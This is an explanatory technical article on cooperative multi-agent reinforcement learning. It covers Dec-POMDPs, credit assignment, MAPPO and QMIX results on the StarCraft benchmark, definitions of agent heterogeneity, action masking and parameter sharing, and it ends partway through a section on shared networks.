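# Parameter sharing and identical-agent assumptions in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

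## Training a team of agents on one reward

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each agent chooses its actions based on its own observations. At each time step, all agents receive the same team reward, a number that measures how well the team is doing. Researchers have applied the approach to warehouse robots, traffic signals, power grids and video games.

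Many of the best-known methods also give every agent the same set of actions and the same observation format, and often the same neural network with the same weights (parameter sharing). Whether this does harm depends on the task, and explaining when it does requires some terms from single-agent reinforcement learning.

### Learning with one agent

At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $u_t$, receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy $\pi(u \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a policy with a high expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

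$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,u) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, u_t = u]$ is the expected return after taking $u$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Averaging it over the policy's actions gives the state value $V^\pi(s)$. Often the agent cannot see the state and receives only a partial observation $z$ of it. It then does better to act on its history $\tau$ of past observations and actions, which a recurrent neural network can summarise.

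Value-based methods learn $Q$ and pick the action with the highest estimate. The standard one, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every step from $s$ to $s'$, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,u) \leftarrow Q(s,u) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u') - Q(s,u)\right].$$

In deep Q-learning, a network with weights $\theta$ estimates the Q-values, and training minimises the squared error $(y - Q(s,u;\theta))^2$, where $y = r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u';\theta^-)$. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, an older copy of the main network that is updated only occasionally. Without this copy, every update to $\theta$ would also change the target $y$. The learner trains on past experience, which it stores in a replay buffer and samples repeatedly.

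Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights $\psi$ of the policy directly. Leaving discounting aside, the gradient of the expected return $J$ is

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s,u)\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi(u \mid s)\right],$$

which makes actions with high values more probable. Estimates of $Q$ from single episodes are noisy, so most methods subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from them. The baseline may depend on anything except the action, because its contribution then vanishes: $\sum_u \pi(u \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(u \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_u \pi(u \mid s) = 0$, the probabilities always summing to one. The usual baseline is the state value, and the difference $A(s,u) = Q(s,u) - V(s)$ is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. A critic is a learned value function that supplies these estimates during training. In practice $r + \gamma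 V(s') - V(s)$ often stands in for the advantage. Most such methods are on-policy, meaning that they learn from data the current policy has just produced, whereas Q-learning can go on reusing old data.

### From one agent to a team

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2026) describes it in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, all agents act at once at each step, each using its own history. Their combined actions, called the joint action, and the state determine the team reward and the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, each of which can run without the other agents' observations. The model is now also applied outside robotics and games. Amato describes recent work on teams of language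 models in which an observation is a prompt and an action is a complete response.

The problem is much harder when each agent acts only on its own history. An agent with two actions and two possible observations has 128 deterministic policies over three steps and 32,768 over four. Two such agents have about a billion possible pairs of policies over four steps.

One way to train a team is to treat it as a single agent whose action is the joint action. If each of $n$ agents has $|U|$ actions, there are $|U|^n$ joint actions. With ten actions each, five agents have 100,000 joint actions and six have a million. Deep Q-learning in its usual form needs one output for each joint action. The resulting policy also needs every agent's observations in one place whenever it acts, so it can't be used for robots that cannot communicate. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, is one system that does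 control all its units centrally, and it handles the large number of joint actions by choosing the parts of each one in sequence.

The opposite approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own data and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Five agents with ten actions each then need only fifty scores in total. But the teammates are learning too, so the environment each agent faces keeps changing. Suppose two agents each press left or right and earn a team reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. While the second agent presses left 80% of the time, the first agent's expected reward for pressing left is 0.8. If the second agent shifts to pressing right 70% of the time, that expected reward falls to 0.3, even though the rules of the game haven't changed. The data in the first agent's replay buffer now reflects the second agent's old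 behavior. Amato reports that early work on deep independent Q-learning got better results without the buffer, partly because agents sampling separately were learning from different episodes.

Even with stable value estimates, the agents can fail to coordinate. Left and right each belong to an optimal pair of actions, so both agents may value them equally. If the agents then choose between them independently at random, they will fail to match half the time.

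Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee when each agent learns independently from the shared reward. Even so, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) calls independent Q-learning a "surprisingly strong baseline". Independent policy-gradient learners that all update at the same time on the same episodes do reach a local optimum of the team's objective, under mild assumptions. This is because the team's gradient splits exactly into one gradient per agent, so the agents' separate updates add up to a gradient step for the whole team.

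Most current methods sit between these two approaches and use centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator, where the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls this by far the most popular form of multi-agent learning, but notes that it has no formal definition. He also doubts that the extra information helps as much as people assume. In theory, under mild assumptions, policy-gradient learning with a centralised critic is equivalent to learning with a separate critic for each agent, and the two often perform similarly in experiments. A centralised critic copes better with changing teammates, but it makes each agent's updates noisier because the effects of the other agents' actions have to average out.

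### Who earned the reward?

That noise is part of the credit-assignment problem, which is to work out how much each agent's action contributed to the team reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, agent $a$ multiplies the gradient of its action's log-probability by the return $R_t$, which is the same for every agent. If four agents win a fight while a fifth walks into a wall, the update reinforces walking into the wall along with the four useful actions.

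The gradient is still right on average, since over enough episodes the fifth agent's team will do slightly better when it joins in. But larger teams need more episodes for this difference to show. If each of $n$ agents adds an independent amount of equal variance to the team reward, an agent's own behaviour accounts for only $1/n$ of the variance it sees, which is under 4% in a team of 27. Real contributions are rarely independent, which makes an agent's effect even harder to isolate, because the value of its action may depend on what another agent did at the same moment.

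### MAPPO in outline

Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) is the most widely used method with a centralised critic, though it does little about credit directly. It extends PPO, a single-agent method that limits how far one update can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the action taken under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be the advantage. Training maximises $\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$, which removes any gain from pushing $\rho$ further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave the critic global information during training and usually had all agents share one policy network. In the plain form of the method, every agent receives the same advantage.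 They also tested independent PPO (IPPO), whose critic sees only local observations. It did about as well on most tasks, which is consistent with Amato's doubts. The centralised critic did better in some of the larger teams. In the card game Hanabi with five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04 points and IPPO 20.75.

### The StarCraft benchmark

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a set of tasks built on the strategy game StarCraft II. SMAC leaves out the game's economy and base-building and keeps only small battles. Each unit on the learning side has its own agent, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy.

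An agent sees units within a radius of nine and can attack within a radius of six, so it has to learn to move into range before attacking. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) made the two ranges equal in an earlier StarCraft set-up. For each visible unit, the agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type. It cannot tell a teammate that is out of sight from a dead one. The actions are four moves, stop, a no-op for dead units, and one attack per enemy. Healing units have heal actions on allies instead of attacks. On the map with 27 marines against 30, each agent therefore has 36 action slots, and the team nominally has about $10^{42}$ joint actions.

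The default team reward is shaped, meaning that it is given during the battle as well as at the end. It counts damage dealt and enemies killed, and adds a bonus for winning. A sparse alternative gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With either reward, a marine that hides receives the same amount as one that kills enemies. The measure of success is the win rate in test battles. Every 10,000 steps, training pauses for 32 of these battles, which are played without exploration, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

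The learning team has one type of unit on some maps and several on others, which matters for claims about treating agents as identical. The win rates below, in per cent, are medians over six training runs by Yu and colleagues. QMIX is a value-based method that trains the agents through one estimate of the team's return.

| Map | Learning team | Enemy | Unit types in team | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
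| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | one | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | one | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | one | 100.0 | 92.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | one | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | one | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | one | 93.8 | 39.1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | one | 88.3 | 9.4 |
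| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | one | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | same | several | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | same | several | 96.9 | 88.3 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | same | several | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | same | several | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | several | 84.4 | 82.8 |
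| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | several | 90.6 | 87.5 |

A map's difficulty is separate from the variety of its units. The three maps on which QMIX did worst all have a team made up of one unit type, so a high score on a hard map doesn't necessarily show that a method can handle agents that differ.

The same figures undercut an early conclusion from the benchmark, that off-policy learning is more sample-efficient. Samvelyan and colleagues drew it because counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), an on-policy method, did far worse than the value-based methods. But MAPPO is also on-policy, and it matched or beat QMIX on most maps with the same number of samples, so something else must have held COMA back, at least in part. COMA is now rarely used.

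SMAC also tests partial observability less severely than its design suggests. Amato describes it as nearly fully observable, so some methods that are unsound in general do well on it, such as critics that use only the state and ignore the agents' histories. Memory still matters on some maps. When Rashid and colleagues removed the recurrent layer from QMIX's agents, the agents could still learn 3s5z, but not the long retreat-and-shoot tactic that 3s_vs_5z requires. A second version of the benchmark, SMACv2, adds randomness and hides more from each agent.

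Comparisons across papers need even more caution. Amato cites a 2022 meta-analysis of 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning. Most of those papers used a single environment, and a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Results for the same algorithm on the same SMAC map differed substantially between papers.

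## What the standard model treats as identical across agents

The paper that introduced COMA, *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, describes a team task with eight symbols:

$$G = \langle S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, \gamma \rangle.$$

The first *QMIX* paper (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) defines the same tuple as the COMA paper, but calls it a Dec-POMDP rather than a stochastic game.

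- $S$ is the set of states.
- $U$ is the set of actions. All agents have the same one, so the joint action $\mathbf{u} = (u^1, \dots, u^n)$ comes from $U^n$.
- $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ is the probability of the next state. It depends on the whole joint action in order, so it can matter which agent did what.
- $r(s, \mathbf{u})$ is the team reward. It has no agent superscript.
- $Z$ is the set of observations, again one set for everybody.
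- $O(s, a)$ gives agent $a$'s observation in state $s$. The agent is an input to this function, so two agents can see different things in the same state.
- $n$ is the number of agents and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

Each agent's policy, $\pi^a(u^a \mid \tau^a)$, does have a superscript, so policies may differ too.

The single $U$ and single $Z$ in these papers are simplifications that the Dec-POMDP doesn't require. Meneghetti and Bianchi (2021), in *Specializing Communication in Heterogeneous Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information*, define it with a separate action set and observation set for each agent. The shared reward, however, is essential. Samvelyan and colleagues use it to distinguish a Dec-POMDP from a partially observable stochastic game, where each agent has its own reward function.

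### Four meanings of "identical"

Someone who calls the agents in a team identical could mean any of these:

- They have the same format: observation vectors of equal length and equally many actions.
- They have the same dynamics and observations, so that if two agents swapped places the game would go on as before.
- They receive the same reward.
- They follow the same policy, choosing each action with the same probability after the same history.

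All agents in the tuple have the same format and the same reward. Their dynamics can differ, because $P$ can depend on $u^1$ and $u^2$ in different ways, and their observations can differ through $O$. The tuple doesn't specify whether the agents should follow the same policy, which is a question about the solution. In the SMAC map 3s5z, a Stalker and a Zealot have the same format and reward but different dynamics. Two Marines have the same format, dynamics and reward, but the best plan might still send one forward and hold the other back.

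Published definitions of "homogeneous" agents combine these meanings in different ways. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call agents homogeneous if they can be put in any other order without changing how the game behaves. They spell this out as equal action sets, observation sets and reward functions, plus a transition function that is symmetric under permutations of the actions. Permuting the actions alone is not quite enough, though. If one Marine stands next to an enemy and the other is across the map, swapping only their actions changes what happens. Their positions and health have to be swapped as well. For a reordering $\sigma$ of the agents, the condition on the dynamics should read

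$$P(\sigma s' \mid \sigma s, \sigma \mathbf{u}) = P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{u}),$$

where $\sigma s$ is the state with the agents' own parts rearranged.

Meneghetti and Bianchi instead require homogeneous agents to have equal action sets and equal observation sets, and to be able to "share the same policy without affecting outcomes". That homogeneous agents can share a policy is therefore true by definition, whereas it needs a proof under the definition that Terry and colleagues use.

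### Padding, merging and masking

A shared format is mostly a matter of convention, because a programmer can give almost any team one. SMAC does this with numbered action slots. According to the documentation for DI-engine, a reinforcement-learning library, slots 0 to 5 hold the no-op, stop and move actions, and attacks start at slot 6. The number of slots is therefore six plus the number of enemies. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula. That makes 14 slots on 3s5z and 70 on the map with 64 Zerglings, and every unit on a map gets the same number, whatever its type.

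Terry and colleagues describe two ways to share a network among agents with different action sets. Merging gives the network an output for every action that any agent has. Padding gives it only as many outputs as the largest action set needs, and agents with fewer actions ignore the rest. Suppose a drone has four actions and a ground robot has six, with none in common. Merging needs ten outputs. Padding needs only six, but output 1 then stands for one action for the drone and a different one for the robot. Observations of different lengths are simpler to handle, since the shorter vectors can be padded with zeros.

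Terry and colleagues prove that a single policy can reproduce any collection of separate policies if each observation identifies its agent, which adding an agent index guarantees. The proof shows only that such a policy exists, and training may not find it, although they present the proof as a convergence result.

Padding and merging both leave outputs that some agents must not use. A mask removes them. Let $m_u = 1$ if action $u$ is available and $m_u = 0$ if not. A value-based agent picks the highest-valued action among those with $m_u = 1$, and its random exploratory actions must come from the same ones. For a policy network with outputs $x_u$, the masked probabilities are

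$$\pi(u \mid \tau) = \frac{m_u e^{x_u}}{\sum_v m_v e^{x_v}}.$$

Unavailable actions get probability zero and the others still sum to one.

The mask is also needed in the training error, which is easier to overlook. The Q-learning target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{u' :\, m'_{u'} = 1} Q(\tau', u'; \theta^-),$$

with $m'$ the mask at the next step. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, the available next actions have values 2 and 3, and an unavailable one happens to have the value 9. The correct target is 3.97. Without the mask it would be 9.91, and the mistake would spread to earlier steps. Nor would experience correct the 9, because the agent never takes that action. Meneghetti and Bianchi accordingly ignore such values both when an agent chooses and when they compute the error. They had earlier used separate input and output modules for each class of agent, and found that zero padding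 with shared modules trained faster.

A similar error can occur in policy-gradient methods. MAPPO divides an action's new probability by its old one. If the agent chose an action with masked probability 0.4, and the update recomputes the probability without the mask as 0.2, the ratio is 0.5 even though the weights haven't changed.

SMAC uses a single action mask for both permanent restrictions, such as unused slots, and restrictions that change from step to step, such as an enemy being out of range. According to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter substitute for the benchmark, SMAC stops with an error if an agent picks an unavailable action.

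The original COMA experiments restricted agents' actions less. Agents could not tell dead enemies from those out of range, and could order attacks on either, with no effect. According to the COMA paper, this made exploration and control harder. A mask therefore makes the task easier, because agents no longer have to learn which attacks are useless.

### When one slot has two meanings

A mask cannot help when a slot is available to two agents but does something different for each, as happens with SMAC's healing units, the Medivacs. *SMAClite* describes the slots after the moves as "target" actions, where target $k$ is enemy $k$ for a fighting unit and ally $k$ for a healer.

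The map MMM2 has ten allies and twelve enemies. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 18 actions for it, so slots 6 to 17 select the targets. With both sides numbered from zero, slot 8 makes a Marine shoot enemy 2 but makes the Medivac heal ally 2, which is an unrelated unit.

In a shared Q-network, the last layer computes $Q(\tau, u) = w_u \cdot h(\tau) + b_u$, where $h(\tau)$ is the network's summary of the history. Action 8 means shooting enemy 2 for a Marine and healing ally 2 for a Medivac, so the same $w_8$ and $b_8$ have to produce both values. This is possible if $h$ differs enough between Marines and Medivacs. But each update from a Marine's attack also shifts the Medivac's estimate for healing, and nine of the ten agents on MMM2 are fighters.

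Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ignoring such differences can be disastrous, but their proof doesn't establish this. In their example, two groups of $N$ agents receive a reward of 1 only if agent $i$ in each group picks action $i$. If all the agents share one action distribution and nothing tells them apart, the best success probability is $(1/N)^{2N}$, which is 1/16 for $N = 2$. They then say that giving each group its own slots raises it to 1. But the agents within a group still share a distribution and still need different actions, so the probability stays at 1/16. It is low because the policy cannot tell agents apart, and it would be the same if every slot had only one meaning.

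Their experiments are better evidence. They gave attacks and heals separate slots (a unified action space), for a total of 28 slots on MMM2. With eight Marines and four Medivacs against 23 Marines, QMIX's win rate rose from 13% to 81%, and MAPPO's from 31% to 74%. On MMM2, which has only one Medivac, QMIX improved from 85% to 99%, but MAPPO fell from 93% to 85%. The modified versions also trained on an extra loss for predicting the other group's choices, so it is unclear from these comparisons how much of the gain came from the separate slots.

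### One reward or several

In the COMA experiments, the team reward at each step was the damage done to the enemy minus half the damage taken. Each kill added 10 points, and a win added 200 plus the team's remaining health. The 2018 QMIX experiments left out the damage taken and rescaled the total to at most 20 per episode.

A designer could instead reward each agent for its own part, for example with the damage it dealt minus half the damage it took. All agents would then have the same reward formula but would usually receive different amounts. A third option is to give agents different goals, such as rewarding Marines for kills and Medivacs for health restored. People might describe any of these three arrangements as agents having "the same kind of reward" or "a common task", but the arrangements can lead to different behaviour.

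Suppose two identical units each either draw the enemy's fire or shoot. Their individual rewards, agent 1's first, are:

| | Agent 2 draws fire | Agent 2 shoots |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 draws fire | −2, −2 | −1, 8 |
| Agent 1 shoots | 8, −1 | 2, 2 |

Each agent does better by shooting, whatever the other does. If the other agent draws fire, shooting earns 8 and drawing fire earns −2. If the other agent shoots, shooting earns 2 and drawing fire earns −1. Two agents that each maximise their own reward will therefore both shoot, for a total of 4. The highest total is 7, which requires one agent to draw fire and accept −1 while the other shoots. According to the COMA paper, a weakness of individual rewards is that they often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice for the team.

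A team-value method such as QMIX needs a single reward. If the designer adds the two agents' rewards, the method learns to estimate the expected sum and optimizes for the outcome with a total of 7. Only the sum counts, so rewards of −1 and 8 are equivalent to 3.5 each. The relative scale of the rewards does matter. If agent 1's rewards were ten times as large, the best total would be 79, with agent 1 shooting and agent 2 drawing fire. The reverse assignment would total −2. If one agent's gain were always an equal loss for the other, every joint action would have a sum of zero and the method would have nothing to learn.

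Adding up rewards also hides how much each agent earned, and the individual value $Q_a$ that a team-value method learns for agent $a$ doesn't recover this information. Rashid and colleagues point out that each $Q_a$ is strictly a utility for ranking actions and does not by itself estimate an expected return.

### Five kinds of difference

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed classification. It starts from a model in which each agent $i$ has its own state set $S^i$ (its position and health, for instance), observation set $Z^i$, action set $U^i$ and reward $r^i$. The function $P^i$ describes how the agent's own state changes, and $P^{-i}$ describes how everything else changes. Rewards may differ, but the stated objective is to maximise their sum, so agents with different rewards are still on one team.

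The table states when agents $i$ and $j$ count as heterogeneous, in the notation used so far, and applies these conditions to a Stalker and a Zealot on 3s5z. In the condition for effects, $x$ and $u$ are the agent's own state and action, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{u}$ are those of everything else.

| Kind | Condition for a difference | Stalker and Zealot |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | $Z^i \ne Z^j$, or $O^i(\cdot \mid s) \ne O^j(\cdot \mid s)$ for some $s$ | Alike: same features, same sight range of nine |
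| Response transition | $S^i \ne S^j$, or $P^i(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{u}) \ne P^j(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ for some $s, \mathbf{u}$ | Different: speed, and damage taken from some attacks |
| Effect transition | $S^i \ne S^j$, or $U^i \ne U^j$, or $P^{-i}(\cdot \mid \bar{s}, x, \bar{u}, u) \ne P^{-j}(\cdot \mid \bar{s}, x, \bar{u}, u)$ for some inputs | Different: a Stalker shoots from a distance, a Zealot fights at close quarters |
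| Objective | $r^i(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{u}) \ne r^j(\cdot \mid s, \mathbf{u})$ for some $s, \mathbf{u}$ | Alike: one team reward |
| Policy | $Z^i \ne Z^j$, or $U^i \ne U^j$, or $\pi^i(\cdot \mid z) \ne \pi^j(\cdot \mid z)$ for some $z$ | Depends on training |

Hu and colleagues illustrate the first four kinds with a small task in which two pairs of agents move to landmarks. In one version, the pairs receive their observations in different orders. In others, the pairs have different top speeds, one pair repels nearby objects while the other attracts them, or the pairs must reach different landmarks. Reordering the inputs would remove the difference in observations, but no change of format would remove the difference in speed.

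Taken literally, some of these conditions are too easy to meet. Two Stalkers standing in different places see different surroundings and move to different places in the same state $s$, so they would count as both observation heterogeneous and response heterogeneous. Agents with individual rewards would also count as heterogeneous even if they shared a reward formula, because two agents rarely earn the same amount at the same moment. A useful test has to swap the two agents' places before comparing them, as in the reordering condition above, and the verdicts in the table assume this. The conditions for effects and policies don't need the swap, because the first already takes the agent's own state as a separate input and the second compares choices after the same observation.

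Padding actions to a common format also moves the difference between agents from $U$ to the transition function, but the agents count as effect heterogeneous either way. If actions are labeled by what they do, such as "attack enemy 2" for a Marine and "heal ally 2" for a Medivac, the two action sets differ. If both agents have slots 0 to 17, the sets are equal, but the same slot has different effects for each agent.

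The differences between Stalkers and Zealots matter because Zealots are especially effective against Stalkers. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues observed battles with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. QMIX's Zealots learned to block the enemy Zealots while its Stalkers fired from a safe distance. Agents trained with VDN, a simpler value-based method, attacked without regard to which units faced each other.

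Unlike the other kinds of heterogeneity, policy heterogeneity describes what training produced. Two Zealots with separate networks will almost certainly learn somewhat different policies, if only because their weights started from different random values, so a difference between their policies is not by itself evidence that the task needs different policies.

### Agents of one type in different situations

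Hu and colleagues also measure how much two agents differ. For a function $F$, such as an observation function or a policy, their distance is

$$d_{ij}^F = \int D\big[F_i(\cdot \mid x),\, F_j(\cdot \mid x)\big]\, p(x)\, dx,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $p(x)$ is how often the input $x$ occurs. They estimate it from the data that the agents collect during training. For an overall measure, a network learns to predict an agent's next state, next observation and reward from its current state and action, and the distance compares the network's internal representations of the agents.

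The distances between agents closely matched their unit types on the harder maps 3s5z_vs_3s6z and MMM2, but often did not on 3s5z and MMM, an easier version of MMM2. On maps where the whole team had one unit type, Hu and colleagues still found differences between agents. They interpret these differences as a division into roles and use them to decide which agents should share a network.

This doesn't mean that the units themselves had become different. The overall measure uses only an agent's own state and action as inputs. Two Marines with equal health may take the same action on opposite flanks and then observe different things because they have different neighbours, and the measure counts this as a difference between the agents. The paper also acknowledges that even agents that behave identically can end up a small distance apart, because the network receives each agent's number.

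Agents of one type can be in different situations, but a shared policy can often handle this. In SMAC's corridor map, the team's Zealots have to block a narrow passage. A Zealot at the end of the line and one in the middle have different neighbours and so receive different observations, which lets one policy give them different actions. It is harder when two agents have the same history but need to act differently. If the two units in the payoff table above begin with the same observation, that observation doesn't determine which of them should draw fire.

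## One network for every agent, with or without an agent index

The standard model lets every agent have its own policy. Parameter sharing removes that freedom by giving all $n$ agents the same weights:

$$\theta^1 = \theta^2 = \dots = \theta^n = \theta.$$

Training adjusts a single network. When the team acts, each agent runs its own copy of the network on its own history, so execution stays decentralised.

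The idea is older than deep learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) found that simulated hunters chasing prey learn faster if they share their policies or their episodes, though sharing requires communication. *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), an early deep-learning version, trained one recurrent Q-network for a whole team and gave it each agent's number as an extra input. In one riddle, a warden repeatedly takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, and a prisoner must announce when everyone has been there. With three prisoners, the shared network learned an optimal strategy, but agents with separate networks learned essentially nothing.

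*Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017) extended three families of single-agent algorithms to teams, on tasks with up to hundreds of agents. Terry and colleagues credit it and another 2017 paper with bringing parameter sharing to deep multi-agent learning, although the riddle experiments came a year earlier. By 2021, *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* described a shared network with an agent index as very common, citing QMIX and COMA as examples.

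### Counting the weights

A typical agent network might have 80 inputs, a 64-unit layer, a 64-unit gated recurrent layer and 11 actions. The recurrent layer has three sets of weights, each with one matrix for the input, one for the previous hidden state and two bias vectors.

| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 80 × 64 + 64 | 5,184 |
| Recurrent layer | 3 × (64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 2 × 64) | 24,960 |
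| Output layer | 64 × 11 + 11 | 715 |
| Total | | 30,859 |

Eight separate networks have 246,872 weights in total, while one network shared by all eight agents still has 30,859. A one-hot index for eight agents has eight entries, with a 1 in the agent's own position and 0 elsewhere. Each entry adds 64 weights to the first layer, so the index adds only 512.

| | Shared, no index | Shared, with index | Separate |
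|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for eight agents | 30,859 | 31,371 | 246,872 |
| Two agents with the same history | Same action probabilities | Can differ | Can differ |
| Data that trains an agent's weights | The whole team's | The whole team's, except for its own index weights | Its own |
| Adding a ninth agent | No new weights | 64 new weights | 30,859 new weights |

The last row assumes that a larger team doesn't change the observation format. Even then, the index is a problem because it fixes the input length. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) reports that agent indices stabilise training on a fixed rail network but prevent the trained policy from running on one of a different size.

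The main attraction of sharing is faster learning, since even 246,872 weights take up little memory. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, concludes that sharing can only shrink the set of policies a learner has to search, which reduces the number of samples it needs by a constant factor. However, the smaller set may not include the best policy.

### Adding up the agents' gradients

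Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the team's expected return with respect to agent $i$'s weights, with all agents' weights equal to $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum over agents:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad g_i = \mathbb{E}\left[A(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{u})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u^i \mid \tau^i)\right].$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ stands for all the agents' histories and $A$ is the advantage of the joint action. Value-based methods do the same with their squared errors. In the riddle experiments, Foerster and colleagues summed the gradients of $(y - Q)^2$ over all agents and time steps, then updated the network once.

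The sum pools the team's experience. With eight agents, a 100-step episode gives a shared network 800 examples, while each of eight separate networks would get 100. If one Marine retreats at low health and the reward increases, the update makes all the Marines more likely to do the same.

Eight agents in one battle provide less information than eight separate battles, though, because their data comes from the same events and the same reward. Suppose each agent's gradient estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two estimates have correlation $c$. The average over $n$ agents then has variance $\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)c)/n$. With eight agents and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is $0.56\sigma^2$, about the same as from averaging 1.8 independent estimates.

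Pooling also assumes that the agents need similar changes to the weights. For a small step of size $\eta$, the expected improvement in the team's return is

$$\text{shared: } \eta\,\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2 = \eta\Big(\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} g_i \cdot g_j\Big), \qquad \text{separate: } \eta \sum_i \|g_i\|^2.$$

The difference comes from the products $g_i \cdot g_j$ between agents, which are positive when two agents need similar changes to the weights and negative when they need opposing ones. For example, if a network has two weights and the gradients are $(4, 1)$ for agent 1 and $(-1, 1)$ for agent 2, their sum is $(3, 2)$ and the shared network improves by $13\eta$. Separate networks that started from the same weights would improve by $19\eta$ in total.

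*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) measures each agent's share of such a sum, for language models that play several roles in a team. With $g = \sum_i g_i$, agent $i$'s share is $g_i \cdot g / \|g\|^2$, and the shares add up to one. In the example above, agent 1's share is 14/13 and agent 2's is −1/13. The negative share means the update makes agent 2's policy slightly worse, although the team as a whole still improves.

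If the two gradients are exactly opposite, they add up to zero and training stops. Either agent could still improve the team's return by changing its weights alone, but any change to shared weights applies to both agents.

Gradients can also be unrelated rather than opposed. If $n$ gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the cosine of the angle between each one and their sum is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.35 for eight agents. Learning slows if the algorithm limits the length of each step, because all the agents share that length. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) calls this gradient dilution. In its experiments, one policy handled $M$ phases of a single-agent task, and the cosine fell almost exactly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, which suggests dilution rather than conflict. The gradients of a team's agents might behave the same way, but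 the experiments didn't test this.

The size of the gradients matters as well as their direction. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced VDN in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* and tested it on Checkers, a task in which one agent earns the team 10 points for an apple and the other earns 1. Sharing weights caused problems on this task, which they attributed to the tenfold difference in values. Since the gradient of a squared error grows with the error, the first agent's errors can dominate the summed gradient. Sharing helped on a fetching task in which both agents earned the same rewards.

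### How agents with the same weights can behave differently

Agents that share one network without an index can still act differently when their histories differ, like the Zealots blocking SMAC's corridor. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* goes too far in saying that such a network never allows agents to develop any differences in behaviour.

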